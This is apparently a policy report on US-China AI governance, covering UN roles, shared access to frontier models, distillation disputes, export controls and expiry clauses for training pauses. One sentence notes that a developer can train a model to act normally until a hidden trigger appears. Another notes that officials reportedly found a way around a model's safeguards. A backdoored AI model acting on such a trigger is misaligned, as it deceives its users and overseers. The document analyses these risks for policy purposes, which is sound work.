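The present American government opposes giving the UN any authority over AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejects "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he argued that AI could not bring a better future if bureaucracies and central control held it back. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had accused international bodies of favouring burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct that don't fit American values, and Chinese companies of influencing those bodies in order to shape standards for surveillance technology.

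Giving every country one vote raises real concerns. Most governments have no frontier laboratory, so they would give up little by accepting a strict rule. WAICO's 37 members would make up almost a fifth of the General Assembly if they voted together, although nothing suggests that members such as Brazil, Serbia and Iran would agree on much.

But the American objection extends beyond its wording. The UN panel controls nothing and only reports on the science, yet the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing its members when the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026.

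The American and Chinese governments both oppose centralized control over their own AI, though their speeches make them sound further apart. Kratsios rejects such control directly, while Beijing prevents it by insisting on consensus and respect for national sovereignty. China can praise the UN warmly because a UN that operates on those terms could not order it to do anything.

### Slow by design

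Even if the United States were willing, a UN body would be slow to set up. World leaders agreed in September 2024 that the UN should have a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. The General Assembly did not create them until August 2025, and the Dialogue first met in July 2026. The Dialogue has no powers, yet it took nearly two years to hold its first meeting, about three times as long as the lag between the best American and Chinese models. WAICO went from proposal to signature in one year, but its founders were already friendly and accepted few known obligations.

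Consensus also lets a single country block an agreement. The General Assembly has sought a treaty to end the production of material for nuclear weapons since 1993. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which would negotiate it, works by consensus, and Pakistan has blocked the talks since 2009. Pakistan argues that a ban on new production would lock in India's larger stock. An AI treaty that froze developers at their current levels would invite the same ladder-kicking objection from China and other countries.

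The slowness of a United Nations body would most weaken the emergency halt that Zeng and his co-authors proposed. A conference of 193 governments cannot decide over a weekend whether to suspend an experiment. Governments would have to agree on the triggers in advance and give a small group the right to act on them, which is a form of the central control that Washington rejects. They could limit that control by making any halt expire after a few weeks unless Washington and Beijing renewed it, much as the draft treaty does with emergency changes to its cap.

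### Two governments first, the UN second

A two-stage design could avoid part of the delay. The United States and China would first agree on the threshold, the inspections and the sequence of steps. They would then take the finished terms to the UN for endorsement, and other countries would join and receive seats on the body that runs the agreement.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University has proposed something similar for nuclear weapons. He wants to extend the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi on human control to Britain, France and Russia and bring it into the UN and other multilateral forums, while Washington and Beijing work out more detailed rules. He thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and that the two governments should agree on red lines instead. He endorsed this sequence for a subject on which the two sides already agreed, and he did not apply it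 to limits on training.

The second stage can be quick. Six governments and the European Union reached the nuclear deal with Iran on 14 July 2015, after years of talks, and the Security Council endorsed it unanimously six days later. The Security Council can also make terms binding on every UN member. The General Assembly cannot, but its endorsement would give AI limits wider support. Five countries hold vetoes in the Security Council, so Cai might reasonably call it another closed club.

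The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a less encouraging precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union put forward identical drafts in August 1967. Other countries pressed for changes, including firmer promises on peaceful technology and disarmament, and the General Assembly approved the result in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The revised treaty still allowed some countries nuclear weapons and denied them to the rest, and the promises the other countries won had no deadlines. This time China would be one of the two drafters, and the resentment would come from the countries whose cause it says it represents, some of which are members of WAICO.

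The drafters could reduce that resentment by letting the wider membership decide some matters in the second stage, so that it isn't merely ceremonial. Washington and Beijing would fix the limit and the inspections, since other governments have little to contribute on how to count American and Chinese chips. Those governments have much more at stake in what the agreement allows them to use, who is told about an incident that crosses their borders, and how the rules would apply to their own developers if they ever reached the threshold, so the wider membership would decide those questions.

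Washington might find UN endorsement easier to accept than a UN agency, because endorsement would give no international staff control over American companies and the American veto in the Security Council would remain. The two governments have also backed each other's AI resolutions at the UN. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI, and in July a Chinese one on helping poorer countries to develop the technology, both by consensus. Both passed under the Biden administration, and neither restricted anything.

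The first stage is still the hard one. By early December 2026, the two governments had announced no terms they could take to the UN.

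## Shared access to frontier models

Any limit would leave Chinese developers without models they might otherwise have built, and American policy already denies them many existing models and chips. A treaty could partly make up for this by giving China technology it lacks, in the manner of Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Shared access need not slow the leader, but it would require the American government to hand over some of the technology it now works hardest to withhold.

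### Five things access can mean

| What China would receive | What it would gain | What the United States would risk | Could Washington withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a model through an interface | The model's work, such as code and analysis | Distillation and misuse | Yes, within hours |
| Early access for defenders against cyberattack | Time to repair software before attackers have an equally strong model | Chinese agencies could look for weaknesses to exploit | Yes, but repairs already made would remain |
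| A model's weights | Full use on its own computers, and a base for further training | Loss of all control, including over safeguards | No |
| Chips or computing time | The means to train and run its own models | A faster rival | Rented time, yes; delivered chips, no |
| Safety methods | Better tests and safeguards | Little, though some methods also improve models | No |

When someone uses a model through an interface, the model stays on the company's servers and only the answers leave. The company can refuse dangerous requests and close the customer's account. It can also read what the customer sends, so China would run a risk too. Wu Xinbo, director of Fudan University's Center for American Studies, said American AI companies could collect customer data and share it with their government or military (Bloomberg, in The Business Times, *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of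 Trump-Xi meeting*).

Early access for defenders is valuable for only a few months, until attackers get a model of similar strength. China benefits a little even when it is left out, because a repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs the update. This doesn't help programs used only in China. An American company could scan those programs and pass on the flaws it found without letting anyone in China use the model, but Chinese operators would have to show the company their software. American officials would object that the Chinese government might learn of a flaw before anyone had repaired it, because China has required makers of network products since 2021 to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days.

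Whoever holds a model's weights can run it offline and retrain it to remove its safeguards. A treaty could forbid retraining, but only inspectors could check whether a country was complying. Chips give the buyer even more freedom, since the buyer decides what to train on them. Supplying chips fits awkwardly into an agreement that caps computing power, because the agreement would provide more of what it is meant to limit. It makes more sense alongside a catch-up allowance, since a chip shortage could double the time the follower needs to catch up.

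### One bargain, worked through

In Scher and Thiergart's scenario of one-sided monitoring, China might be compensated with the previous generation of models or a share of the economic gains. Neither is simple to write into a treaty.

In the thresholds example, the follower's largest training run was a tenth the size of the leader's and grew fourfold a year. Suppose the leader's previous model took three times as much compute to train as the follower's best, and the leader gives the follower that model on the day the agreement starts.

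If the agreement includes a catch-up allowance, the follower could train a model equal to the shared one by itself after *t* years, where 4ᵗ = 3, or about nine and a half months. The shared model would then be almost useless to it, but the follower would still have to stop at the ceiling. If the agreement instead freezes the follower at its present level, the shared model stays useful for as long as the freeze lasts. The leader would also stay a generation ahead throughout, with a lead of 3.3 times instead of ten, which would reduce the complaint about ranking but not remove it.

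A treaty would also need to set a date for sharing each model, because "the previous generation" is too vague. Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April 2026 and released Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards, on 9 June. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, the host cites a co-founder of Zhipu AI who expects a Chinese model of that strength before the end of the year, and an American think tank that expects one in February 2027. By these forecasts, China would have gained about seven or eight months if Anthropic had handed over Mythos when Fable 5 came out, and nothing if it had waited until the following spring.

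The form of delivery matters as much. If China received the old model only through an interface, the United States could cut off access within hours, while China might need months to restart the training it had given up. If China received the weights, it could keep them, but it would want to know that they were safe to use. A developer can train a model to behave normally until it encounters a particular trigger, and testers have no reliable way to find every trigger.

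Paying China a share of the gains would avoid these problems but create others. If American frontier companies had revenue of 200 billion dollars a year and paid China 5 per cent, China would receive 10 billion dollars, around 0.05 per cent of its economy. If the treaty counted profit instead of revenue, companies that spent all their revenue on data centres would owe nothing. Congress would have to approve the payments, and a later Congress could stop them. According to The Business Times, officials in Beijing have expressed fear that someone might use models like Mythos as weapons against China. Payments to the treasury would not address this fear, because they would not repair a power company's software before an attack.

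### What the United States withholds

Under the American export rules of January 2026, Chinese companies may buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not its best. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by three researchers at Fudan University, reports that the American government takes a share of the revenue and that the chips must pass through the United States for testing. Reuters reported during Trump's visit to Beijing in May that the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese buyers, each for up to 75,000 chips. That would allow at most about 750,000 chips. Nvidia had delivered none when the researchers wrote later that month.

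The H200 approvals are an exception to a policy that has mostly grown stricter. Cai Cuihong, of the same Fudan centre, traced its history in an interview published in August, Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). The first Trump administration targeted particular companies, putting Huawei on the Entity List, a Commerce Department register of firms that need special permission to receive American technology. The Biden administration tried to restrict China's ability to build frontier AI, restricting exports of advanced chips in 2022, then of high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools in 2024. In Cai's account, the second Trump administration also wants other countries to adopt American AI and standards. She thinks all three administrations saw China as America's most important competitor in AI.

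American companies also impose their own restrictions. In 2025 Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies. When it found that its Mythos model could discover unknown software flaws, it kept the model from the public and set up Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access so they can repair their systems. Anthropic began with about 50 partners, who found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Each new partner has to meet Anthropic's security requirements. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing the Financial Times, names fourteen of the countries, including France, India, Japan and South Korea. All fourteen are on good terms with Washington. No Chinese institution belongs to the project, according to Brookings.

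Project Glasswing already gives defenders early access, so a negotiator who wanted to offer China the same would not have to invent a scheme. But the offer would need American government approval, and existing partners might not want Chinese organisations to learn which flaws they had found.

### Distillation

Distilling a rival's model gives a developer access that the rival has not agreed to. Shortly before the May summit, the White House's science office issued a memorandum in which it accused foreign actors, mostly based in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. The office called for agencies and companies to share intelligence and coordinate their defences. Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers, including Alibaba's Qwen team. Ng and Chan reported that Beijing calls such claims "groundless".

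Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because the companies hold the account records that would show who asked for what. The two governments have still begun to threaten each other over it. Treasury Secretary Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, and China's Commerce Ministry promised "all necessary measures" in response. According to The Business Times, Chinese officials were considering putting American AI companies on a restricted list of their own.

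The dispute over distillation would carry over into any agreement that gave China access to American models. If the agreement allowed distillation, Chinese laboratories could keep what they had learned after Washington closed their accounts, so Washington could not fully reverse an offer that looked easy to withdraw. This might make the offer more attractive to Beijing than an ordinary account. If the agreement banned distillation, the American company would have to monitor its Chinese customers closely, and an episode in July 2026 gave an idea of how they might react.

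That month China's National Vulnerability Database, run by the industry ministry, warned of "backdoor" vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The Global Times, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the warning came after Anthropic acknowledged putting tracking code in the tool to prevent illicit distillation. A security expert whom the newspaper did not name accused Western governments of "politicized double standards" and said the real purpose was to target China.

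A backdoor usually means a hidden way into a system, which is more serious than code that reports how people use a program. The newspaper does not describe anyone using the code to take over a computer. An anonymous source in a state newspaper is also weak evidence of what Chinese programmers think. But officials did issue a warning, and a treaty would not resolve the underlying conflict, in which an American company sees the code as protection against theft and a Chinese security official sees it as surveillance by a foreign firm.

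### Access that Washington can switch off

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5, which the company had released three days earlier, and from Mythos 5, its strongest model for cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. The government gave no specific details of the danger in its letter, but Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, a flaw it considered too minor to justify the recall.

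Two weeks later the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). The administration lifted the controls on Fable 5 after 18 days (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, defended the curbs as a way to keep infrastructure safe (Seth, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*, 2026).

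The order cut off customers in allied countries as abruptly as everyone else, which makes it more troubling for a bargain over access than an order aimed only at China would be. If Chinese companies had been using Fable under an agreement that also stopped Chinese laboratories from training an equally strong model, the order would have left those companies with neither an American model nor a Chinese equivalent. Even an American president who never meant to cut them off could use the possibility as leverage in a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan.

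China's self-reliance policy is meant to end this kind of exposure. Xi called for self-reliance in AI at a Politburo study session in April 2025, and the five-year plan to 2030 prioritises frontier technologies, including AI. According to the Fudan researchers, domestic suppliers provided more than 41 per cent of the AI accelerator chips shipped in China in 2025. But *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) cites practitioners at the World AI Conference in Shanghai who said Huawei's chips were roughly two generations behind the best foreign ones. For frontier training, Chinese laboratories still rely largely on advanced Nvidia hardware that they access through partners abroad.

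Denying companies access to a model can also push them towards self-reliance. DeepSeek had relied on its founder's money, but it raised 7.4 billion dollars from outside investors after Anthropic unveiled Mythos. Yang, Liu and Osawa, writing in The Information, attribute the change to Mythos, citing three people familiar with the founder's thinking. Chinese firms already sold cheaper AI, and Thorbecke (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI* that the June shutdown let them advertise it as more reliable too.

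China's response to the H200 offer suggests that Beijing would distrust revocable access even to goods it badly needs. The Fudan researchers wrote that sending the chips through American testing had heightened Chinese fears of tampering and backdoors. They thought China was unlikely to accept "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access, or to build critical computing systems on foreign supplies it considers insecure. Trump said China had not approved the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips. Both explanations may be true, since distrust of American supply gives China a good reason to develop its own chips.

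Drafters could give the United States a reason to maintain access by ending China's duty to observe the limit on the day Washington cuts access off. This would also give China some protection against a cut-off. But if the United States suspended access over a sudden safety problem, like the one officials believed they had found in June, China would be freed from the limit. An exception for short emergencies would fix this, but it would invite a dispute about each emergency. Handing over model weights or chips would avoid the problem because nobody could take them back, but American negotiators would resist doing so for the same reason.

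### What China offers and what it asks for

China's own offers of shared AI go mostly to developing countries. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi promised 5,000 training opportunities over five years and access to a Chinese early-warning weather model for 30 countries. Chinese companies have also released many strong models with downloadable weights, so foreigners, including Americans, can keep copies regardless of what Beijing later decides. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 during the same conference and called it the world's largest open-source model.

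Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories keep their models open more for business reasons than for political ones. The laboratories earn little from text models at home, and a growing share of their revenue comes from abroad. Beijing may also be reconsidering this openness. Officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) to discuss limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models and toughening penalties for the theft of AI technology, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Laboratory leaders told Graylin that they had felt no pressure to close their models, so the plan may be narrow, contested or unknown to them.

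If Beijing restricted its best models, it would find it harder to describe American restrictions as pure domination. But the two governments would then agree that some models are too dangerous to give to everyone. In the summer, a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster proposed something similar, with access to future models depending on their power and risks.

The Chinese people Graylin met in Shanghai mainly wanted fewer restrictions from the United States. He ranked their requests by how often and how strongly he heard them, and removal from American sanctions, export-control and risk lists came first. Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying against designations they considered unjustified, while Huawei had accepted that its own was permanent. People also wanted access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's most advanced chips. They thought this was more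 achievable than access to the extreme-ultraviolet machines that chipmakers use for the finest circuits.

The lists had become contentious in June, when the Pentagon added Alibaba and the carmaker BYD to its list of firms that it says support the Chinese military. Beijing responded with export controls on two American companies, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. Graylin proposes that Washington remove a few firms as a conditional trial, since it could relist them. Sceptics reply that removal would give Chinese companies real capability in return for goodwill.

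A Chinese think tank also asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, and Amodei refused, according to Brookings. By August, officials in Beijing were questioning why Anthropic denied China its models for "normal purposes", people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. Neither account mentions an offer to accept a limit in return.

Several people at the Shanghai conference came closest to proposing a trade. They argued that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let Chinese laboratories have more computing power, because a laboratory short of chips is more likely to cut corners on testing. They linked chips to safety work but did not offer to limit anything. The argument is also convenient for people who want chips, since a laboratory that received them could use them all for a stronger model.

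The label for offering access to American frontier models in exchange for a limit is *no statement found*. Chinese officials and companies have asked for an end to restrictions, and a few have asked for a model, but no named expert is on record proposing the exchange. This silence is weak evidence of what Beijing would accept in private talks. A public request might look like an admission that self-reliance had failed, and a laboratory that expects to match Mythos within months has little reason to accept a limit on its future development in exchange for access to it.

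Cai comes closer to declining shared access than to requesting it. In the August interview she said that core model capabilities, training data, advanced chips and military uses were unlikely to become a focus of cooperation soon. She saw cooperation as suited to problems that cross borders and do not require either side to open its most sensitive technology, so she supported common methods for testing whether a model contains malicious code, makes biological or chemical weapons easier to build, or departs from human aims while it works. Sharing safety methods therefore has the label *endorsed*.

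### Arming a rival

Secretary of State Marco Rubio raised the American objection after the May summit, saying it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to "a country that could reverse engineer it and leapfrog it", although Trump had said certain chips could go to China. Paul Triolo, an analyst who favours talks with China, has called Chinese access to the newest American models "politically radioactive" in Washington.

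Rubio's objection is very strong for weights and advanced chips, which China could use against the United States long after an agreement had collapsed, but weaker for a model that China will soon be able to match. If the forecasts for a Chinese Mythos are right, refusing access would delay China by less than a year, and the Chinese model that follows will be outside any American control. A supporter of the bargain would weigh the risk of sharing an older model against that outcome. A critic would answer that an attack would do the most damage in the months before China catches up, because neither side will have finished repairing its software.

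Brookings' Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander want to avoid the argument by sharing methods but not models or chips. American and Chinese specialists would compare their methods for testing models before release, attacking them to find weaknesses and keeping them inside secure environments. A better test for dangerous behaviour does not by itself make a model more capable. American officials set a precedent in the 1960s when they spoke publicly about the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would install its own.

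The separation is not perfect. Researchers began training models on people's ratings of their answers partly to make AI follow human intentions, but this also made chatbots much more useful. A detailed test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons can reveal which steps are hard. The two sides would therefore have to leave some methods out.

Demand in China may also be modest. Graylin found that frontier laboratories there treat safety mostly as regulatory compliance, and that officials mostly use the word to mean control over information. But several people he met supported an international standard for safety tests unprompted, and he thought joint work against cyber, biological and chemical misuse had better prospects than work on loss of control.

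MacCarthy and Schonander do not want either government to share methods in return for anything. They want each to adopt good practices for its own reasons, and they explicitly reject a trade in which China would receive better chips for restraint. An exchange of methods on those terms could start without settling which country is ahead. But it would give Beijing very little in return for accepting a limit, because a Chinese laboratory that stopped training would get only better tests for the models it already had.

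## Expiry dates and review clauses

Beijing could more easily accept a limit that offers it little if it knew the limit would end soon. The United States would not have to give up any chips, weights or secrets to agree to an end date. But once the limit ended, both countries could resume the development that had worried them, whether or not anyone had made it safer.

### Four ways for a limit to end

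With a fixed end date, the limit lapses on a day named in the treaty. Under renewal by vote, it lapses on that day unless the members choose to continue it. Under periodic review, the members meet every year or two to reconsider the threshold, and the old threshold stays in force until they agree on a new one. A conditional limit ends once someone shows that a particular condition has been met, for instance that developers can build stronger systems safely.

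The devices differ most when the two governments disagree. Suppose that each has a veto over any joint decision.

| Device | If the governments disagree | Can the leader alone keep the limit in force? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed end date | The limit lapses | No |
| Renewal by vote | The limit lapses | No |
| Periodic review | The limit continues | Yes |
| End on a condition | The limit continues until the judge is satisfied | Yes, if the leader is the judge or can block the judge's finding |

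A fixed expiry date best answers the complaint that a temporary restriction becomes permanent. A renewable limit answers it almost as well if each extension needs China's consent and has a maximum length. A renewable limit also lets the United States end the restriction at any renewal, perhaps while it is still ahead in AI.

Under periodic review, the country leading in AI could still veto lifting the limit, as it could under the draft treaty that caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP. China would have the same veto, but the veto is more useful to the country that was ahead when the limit began.

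### How the nuclear treaty lost its end date

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty first ran for 25 years. Its members then had to decide by majority whether to continue it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods (Kimball and Rydell, *The NPT in 1995*, 2020). Thomas Graham, a lawyer at the American arms control agency, had argued beforehand that the treaty would not end automatically after 25 years, even if the members failed to decide.

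Many countries without nuclear weapons wanted to decide again every few decades whether to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They thought regular reviews and a periodic vote on extension were their only leverage over the nuclear powers, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. But United Nations records of the 1995 conference show that only 14 countries sponsored Indonesia's proposal to extend the treaty by 25 years at a time, while 111 sponsored Canada's proposal to make it permanent. Those 111 were already a majority of the treaty's 178 members, and the conference adopted the permanent extension without a vote.

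In exchange, Indonesia, South Africa and others obtained stronger reviews every five years and a programme of disarmament. It included a nuclear test ban treaty by September 1996, talks on ending production of bomb material, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to cut arsenals. Canadian ambassador Christopher Westdal called the aim "permanence with accountability".

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) made it permanent in 1995, but the measures agreed alongside that decision have stalled. Governments finished negotiating the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and talks on bomb material remain blocked. The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document. Du Preez wrote in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*, 26 years after the bargain, that the members were at least as divided as they had been in 1995.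 A dissatisfied country can complain at a review, but it has little to bargain with unless extension is put to a vote.

There was also a security argument for making the NPT permanent. An expert interviewed in the PIR Center's *Experts on the NPT Indefinite Extension* (2025) thinks a fixed term would have been "a death sentence for the treaty".

China came close to supporting the fixed term. In the Wilson Center's *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (2016), Sha, who in practice led the Chinese delegation in 1995, said that Beijing had decided to back a 25-year term just before he reached New York. Officials who favoured a fixed term argued that a permanent treaty would let five countries keep their bombs indefinitely, and that rich countries had not kept their promise to help others with peaceful nuclear technology.

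Sha said he persuaded his leaders to change course. He pointed out that many developing countries friendly to China had sponsored permanence and that a majority already supported it. He also argued that a fixed term would encourage proliferation, because any government could immediately start preparing for the day it could legally have nuclear weapons.

Sha gave this account 21 years later, and he is its hero. He was discussing nuclear weapons, and China was then one of the privileged states. Under an AI freeze, China's position would be closer to that of the countries that wanted the treaty to come up for renewal.

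### The Iran deal's calendar

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set different expiry dates for different provisions. United Nations restrictions on arms sales would end after five years and those on ballistic missiles after eight. Iran accepted its main limits on centrifuges for ten years and limits on the purity and quantity of its enriched uranium for 15. Inspectors would monitor its centrifuge production for 20 years and its uranium ore for 25. Iran's promise never to seek nuclear weapons had no end date.

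Opponents of the deal made these dates one of their main objections. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told Congress in March 2015 that Iran could legally build a huge enrichment programme once the restrictions expired. President Obama conceded a month later that Iran's breakout time might have shrunk almost to zero by the thirteenth year or so. When President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, before any of the dates had arrived, he called the sunset provisions totally unacceptable.

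An American president who agreed to a two-year AI limit would probably face the same criticism that the Iran nuclear deal drew for its expiry dates. But that deal restricted only Iran's nuclear work, so its expiry would have freed only Iran. The expiry of a mutual AI limit would free American companies as well as Chinese ones.

Iran could not rely on the dates either. Any of the other parties could demand the return of United Nations sanctions, and the Security Council could stop this only by passing a resolution, which a permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany made that demand in August 2025, about seven weeks before the remaining United Nations measures were due to end, and the sanctions came back in September. China and Russia called the move legally void and, with Iran, maintained that the measures had expired on schedule in October. If Chinese negotiators want certainty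 about when an AI limit will end, they will have to examine any clause that lets the other side restore it.

### A clock inside the pause

A pause may become harder to sustain the longer it lasts. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leader and a follower that both stop advancing but distrust each other.

In the model, the follower advances in two ways. Its own research moves it forward at speed *a*. Diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader, closes a fixed share *δ* of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stops when the gap is *G*, and the follower's own research speed stays constant, the follower draws level after

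*T* = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months.

Diffusion slows as the gap narrows, so the follower closes the last part of the gap mostly through its own research. Suppose a follower is six months behind and needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. By the formula, diffusion must supply about 80 per cent of the follower's progress at the start. The follower closes roughly 69 per cent of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six.

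If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but they keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. A secret programme therefore needs less time to catch up if it starts later in the pause. In the example, it needs 12 months if it starts when the pause does, 8.6 months if it starts a year later and 5.7 months if it starts two years later. The other country has to discover the programme and respond within that time.

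Gan then asks what monitoring each government would pay for. He gives a country 2.5 points if both countries keep to the pause, 3.2 if it breaks the pause and the other side doesn't respond in time, and 1 if both race. A government that cheats can expect an average of 3.2 − 2.2*p* points, where *p* is the chance that the other side catches it in time. Cheating stops being worthwhile when *p* reaches about 32 per cent. When there is less time to respond, inspectors have to search more intensively to keep *p* the same, which costs more.

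Neither government will accept inspections that impose a burden greater than the 1.5 points it gains from pausing instead of racing. In the example, the burden of the inspections needed to deter cheating reaches 1.5 points at month 18.9, when the response time has fallen to 6.9 months. Inspections could still deter cheating after that, but neither government would accept them. Even before month 18.9, a government that cheated might get away with it, because the chance of detection is 32 per cent.

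Gan's values for the points and the cost of monitoring are illustrative, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. He also assumes that the leader can restart at once, that the follower always has 12 months to answer a secret advance by the leader, and that the pause is scheduled to last 36 months. He treats overtaking the leader even briefly as a decisive success, although in his simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. Changing one assumption at a time moves the date a good deal.

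| Change to the example | Last month in which both would pay for enough monitoring |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower's response time also shrinks, from 12 months | 12.4 |
| Diffusion supplies 41 per cent of the follower's initial progress, not 81 | 2.5 |
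| Both sides do the same amount of verified safety research | 25.5 |

When Gan instead uses the much higher disaster risks from the scenario behind his model, the leader at first would not restart even if it caught the follower cheating, because a race would be too dangerous. Monitoring therefore cannot deter cheating until month 6.1, and by month 10.4 it costs too much.

### How long a pause could last

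In the model, a fixed end date improves security because near the end of a pause, a secret programme no longer has time to overtake the leader before the leader restarts on schedule. At month 18.9 in the example, the follower would need 6.9 months to overtake the leader, so a pause due to end by about month 25 would avoid the period when adequate monitoring costs too much. The month 25 figure comes from adding two of Gan's results. He does not calculate it himself, and his game does not cover every way a pause can expire.

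A longer pause would need cheaper monitoring or a slower build-up of compute. Gan developed the model partly to test Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China stop AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040. At the example's costs, a five-year pause would become unsustainable well before its end.

Negotiators could keep a training limit from becoming outdated as quickly by also limiting new chips. But if each country kept the chips it had, the American advantage in computing power would last as long as the limit, and China could again object that the agreement preserved an American lead.

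A catch-up allowance also makes a long pause harder to police. Gan finds that if a 12-month lead is decisive, two countries equal in both capability and compute would stop paying for enough monitoring at month 12.4. If a six-month lead is decisive, they could not begin the pause at all. China would still have less compute after catching up in capability, so its case would probably be less extreme than that of two equal countries. Even so, the catch-up allowance, which best answers the complaint about ranking, works better with a short pause than with a long one.

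### When safety research is late

A short limit may expire before researchers have made the next generation of AI safe. In Gan's scenario, an unrestrained race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. A mutual pause lowers that to 27 per cent if it lasts 12 months, 7 per cent if it lasts 24 and 2.3 per cent if it lasts 36, so most of the reduction comes from the first two years.

Those figures assume that safety knowledge grows steadily and that all danger ends when the first country completes its most advanced system. If the second country's development remains dangerous until it finishes too, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79 per cent. Real research is also less regular than the model. A team might learn little for three years and then solve the problem, and the drafters of a treaty cannot know that date in advance.

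The best answer is renewal by mutual consent. If the two governments had set the pause at 24 months and both thought the research needed more time, they could extend it by, say, six months at a time. China could refuse, so the United States could not make the pause permanent on its own. But either government could also refuse because it saw an advantage in racing, however dangerous the next systems were.

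### Preparing for the last day

Sha's warning about a fixed term applies to AI as well. Laboratories could spend the pause buying chips and collecting ideas, then use them all on the first day after it ends. At Gan's rate of growth, installed compute would be 16 times larger after two years. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, the largest possible training run would use 144 times as much effective compute as before the pause. A pause that ended in such a jump might be more dangerous than steady progress.

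Drafters could lift the limit in steps. In the thresholds example, the leader's largest run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the follower's used a tenth as much. Suppose the ceiling rises to four times the leader's old level when a two-year pause ends, then quadruples every six months. Suppose also that both countries' compute keeps doubling every six months and that each trains the largest model it can.

| Months after the pause | Leader's largest run (FLOP) | Follower's largest run (FLOP) | Leader's advantage |
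|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 10²⁷ | 8 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 times |
| 6 | 8 × 10²⁷ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 5 times |
| 12 | 3.2 × 10²⁸ | 3.2 × 10²⁷ | 10 times |

Lifting the limit in steps spreads the leader's jump over a year, which makes the end of the limit safer and gives the follower some months of near-equality. The ceiling never holds the follower back. But after that year the leader is ahead tenfold again, because no expiry clause can by itself change who has more chips.

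The other safeguard is to continue inspections after the limit expires, as the Iran deal would have done for centrifuge production and uranium ore. If each government kept declaring its chips for five more years, the other would see any sudden build-up, and the two could restore the limit without having to find all the chips again. China might object that giving foreigners the right to count its chips is also a restriction, so the inspections would need their own, later end date.

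### Losing the power to stop

Governments that let a limit lapse may be unable to bring it back. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes fifteen developments that could make it harder or impossible for governments to restrain AI, and sorts them by how reversible they are.

Barnett counts a country's refusal of inspection as reversible because the country can change its mind. He thinks it would be difficult, but possible, to track chips again once they have spread widely. Nobody can erase knowledge of a better algorithm. A developer also can't prove that it has deleted a dangerous model, because training leaves many copies and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. Training such a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so once such a model exists, inspectors would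 have to watch small clusters as well as large data centres.

Ending a limit too early could do more harm than ending it too late. Keeping a limit for an extra year delays progress by a year, but if governments end it a year too early and someone builds a model that automates AI research, they may never be able to impose another. Barnett adds that nobody can recognise the point of no return in advance, so he recommends acting early.

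But the same reasoning would support every extension. If nobody can tell when the danger has passed, the cautious choice is always to extend the limit for another year, so a temporary limit becomes permanent. Barnett also wants governments to keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places, partly through export controls on manufacturing equipment, for which he gives no end date.

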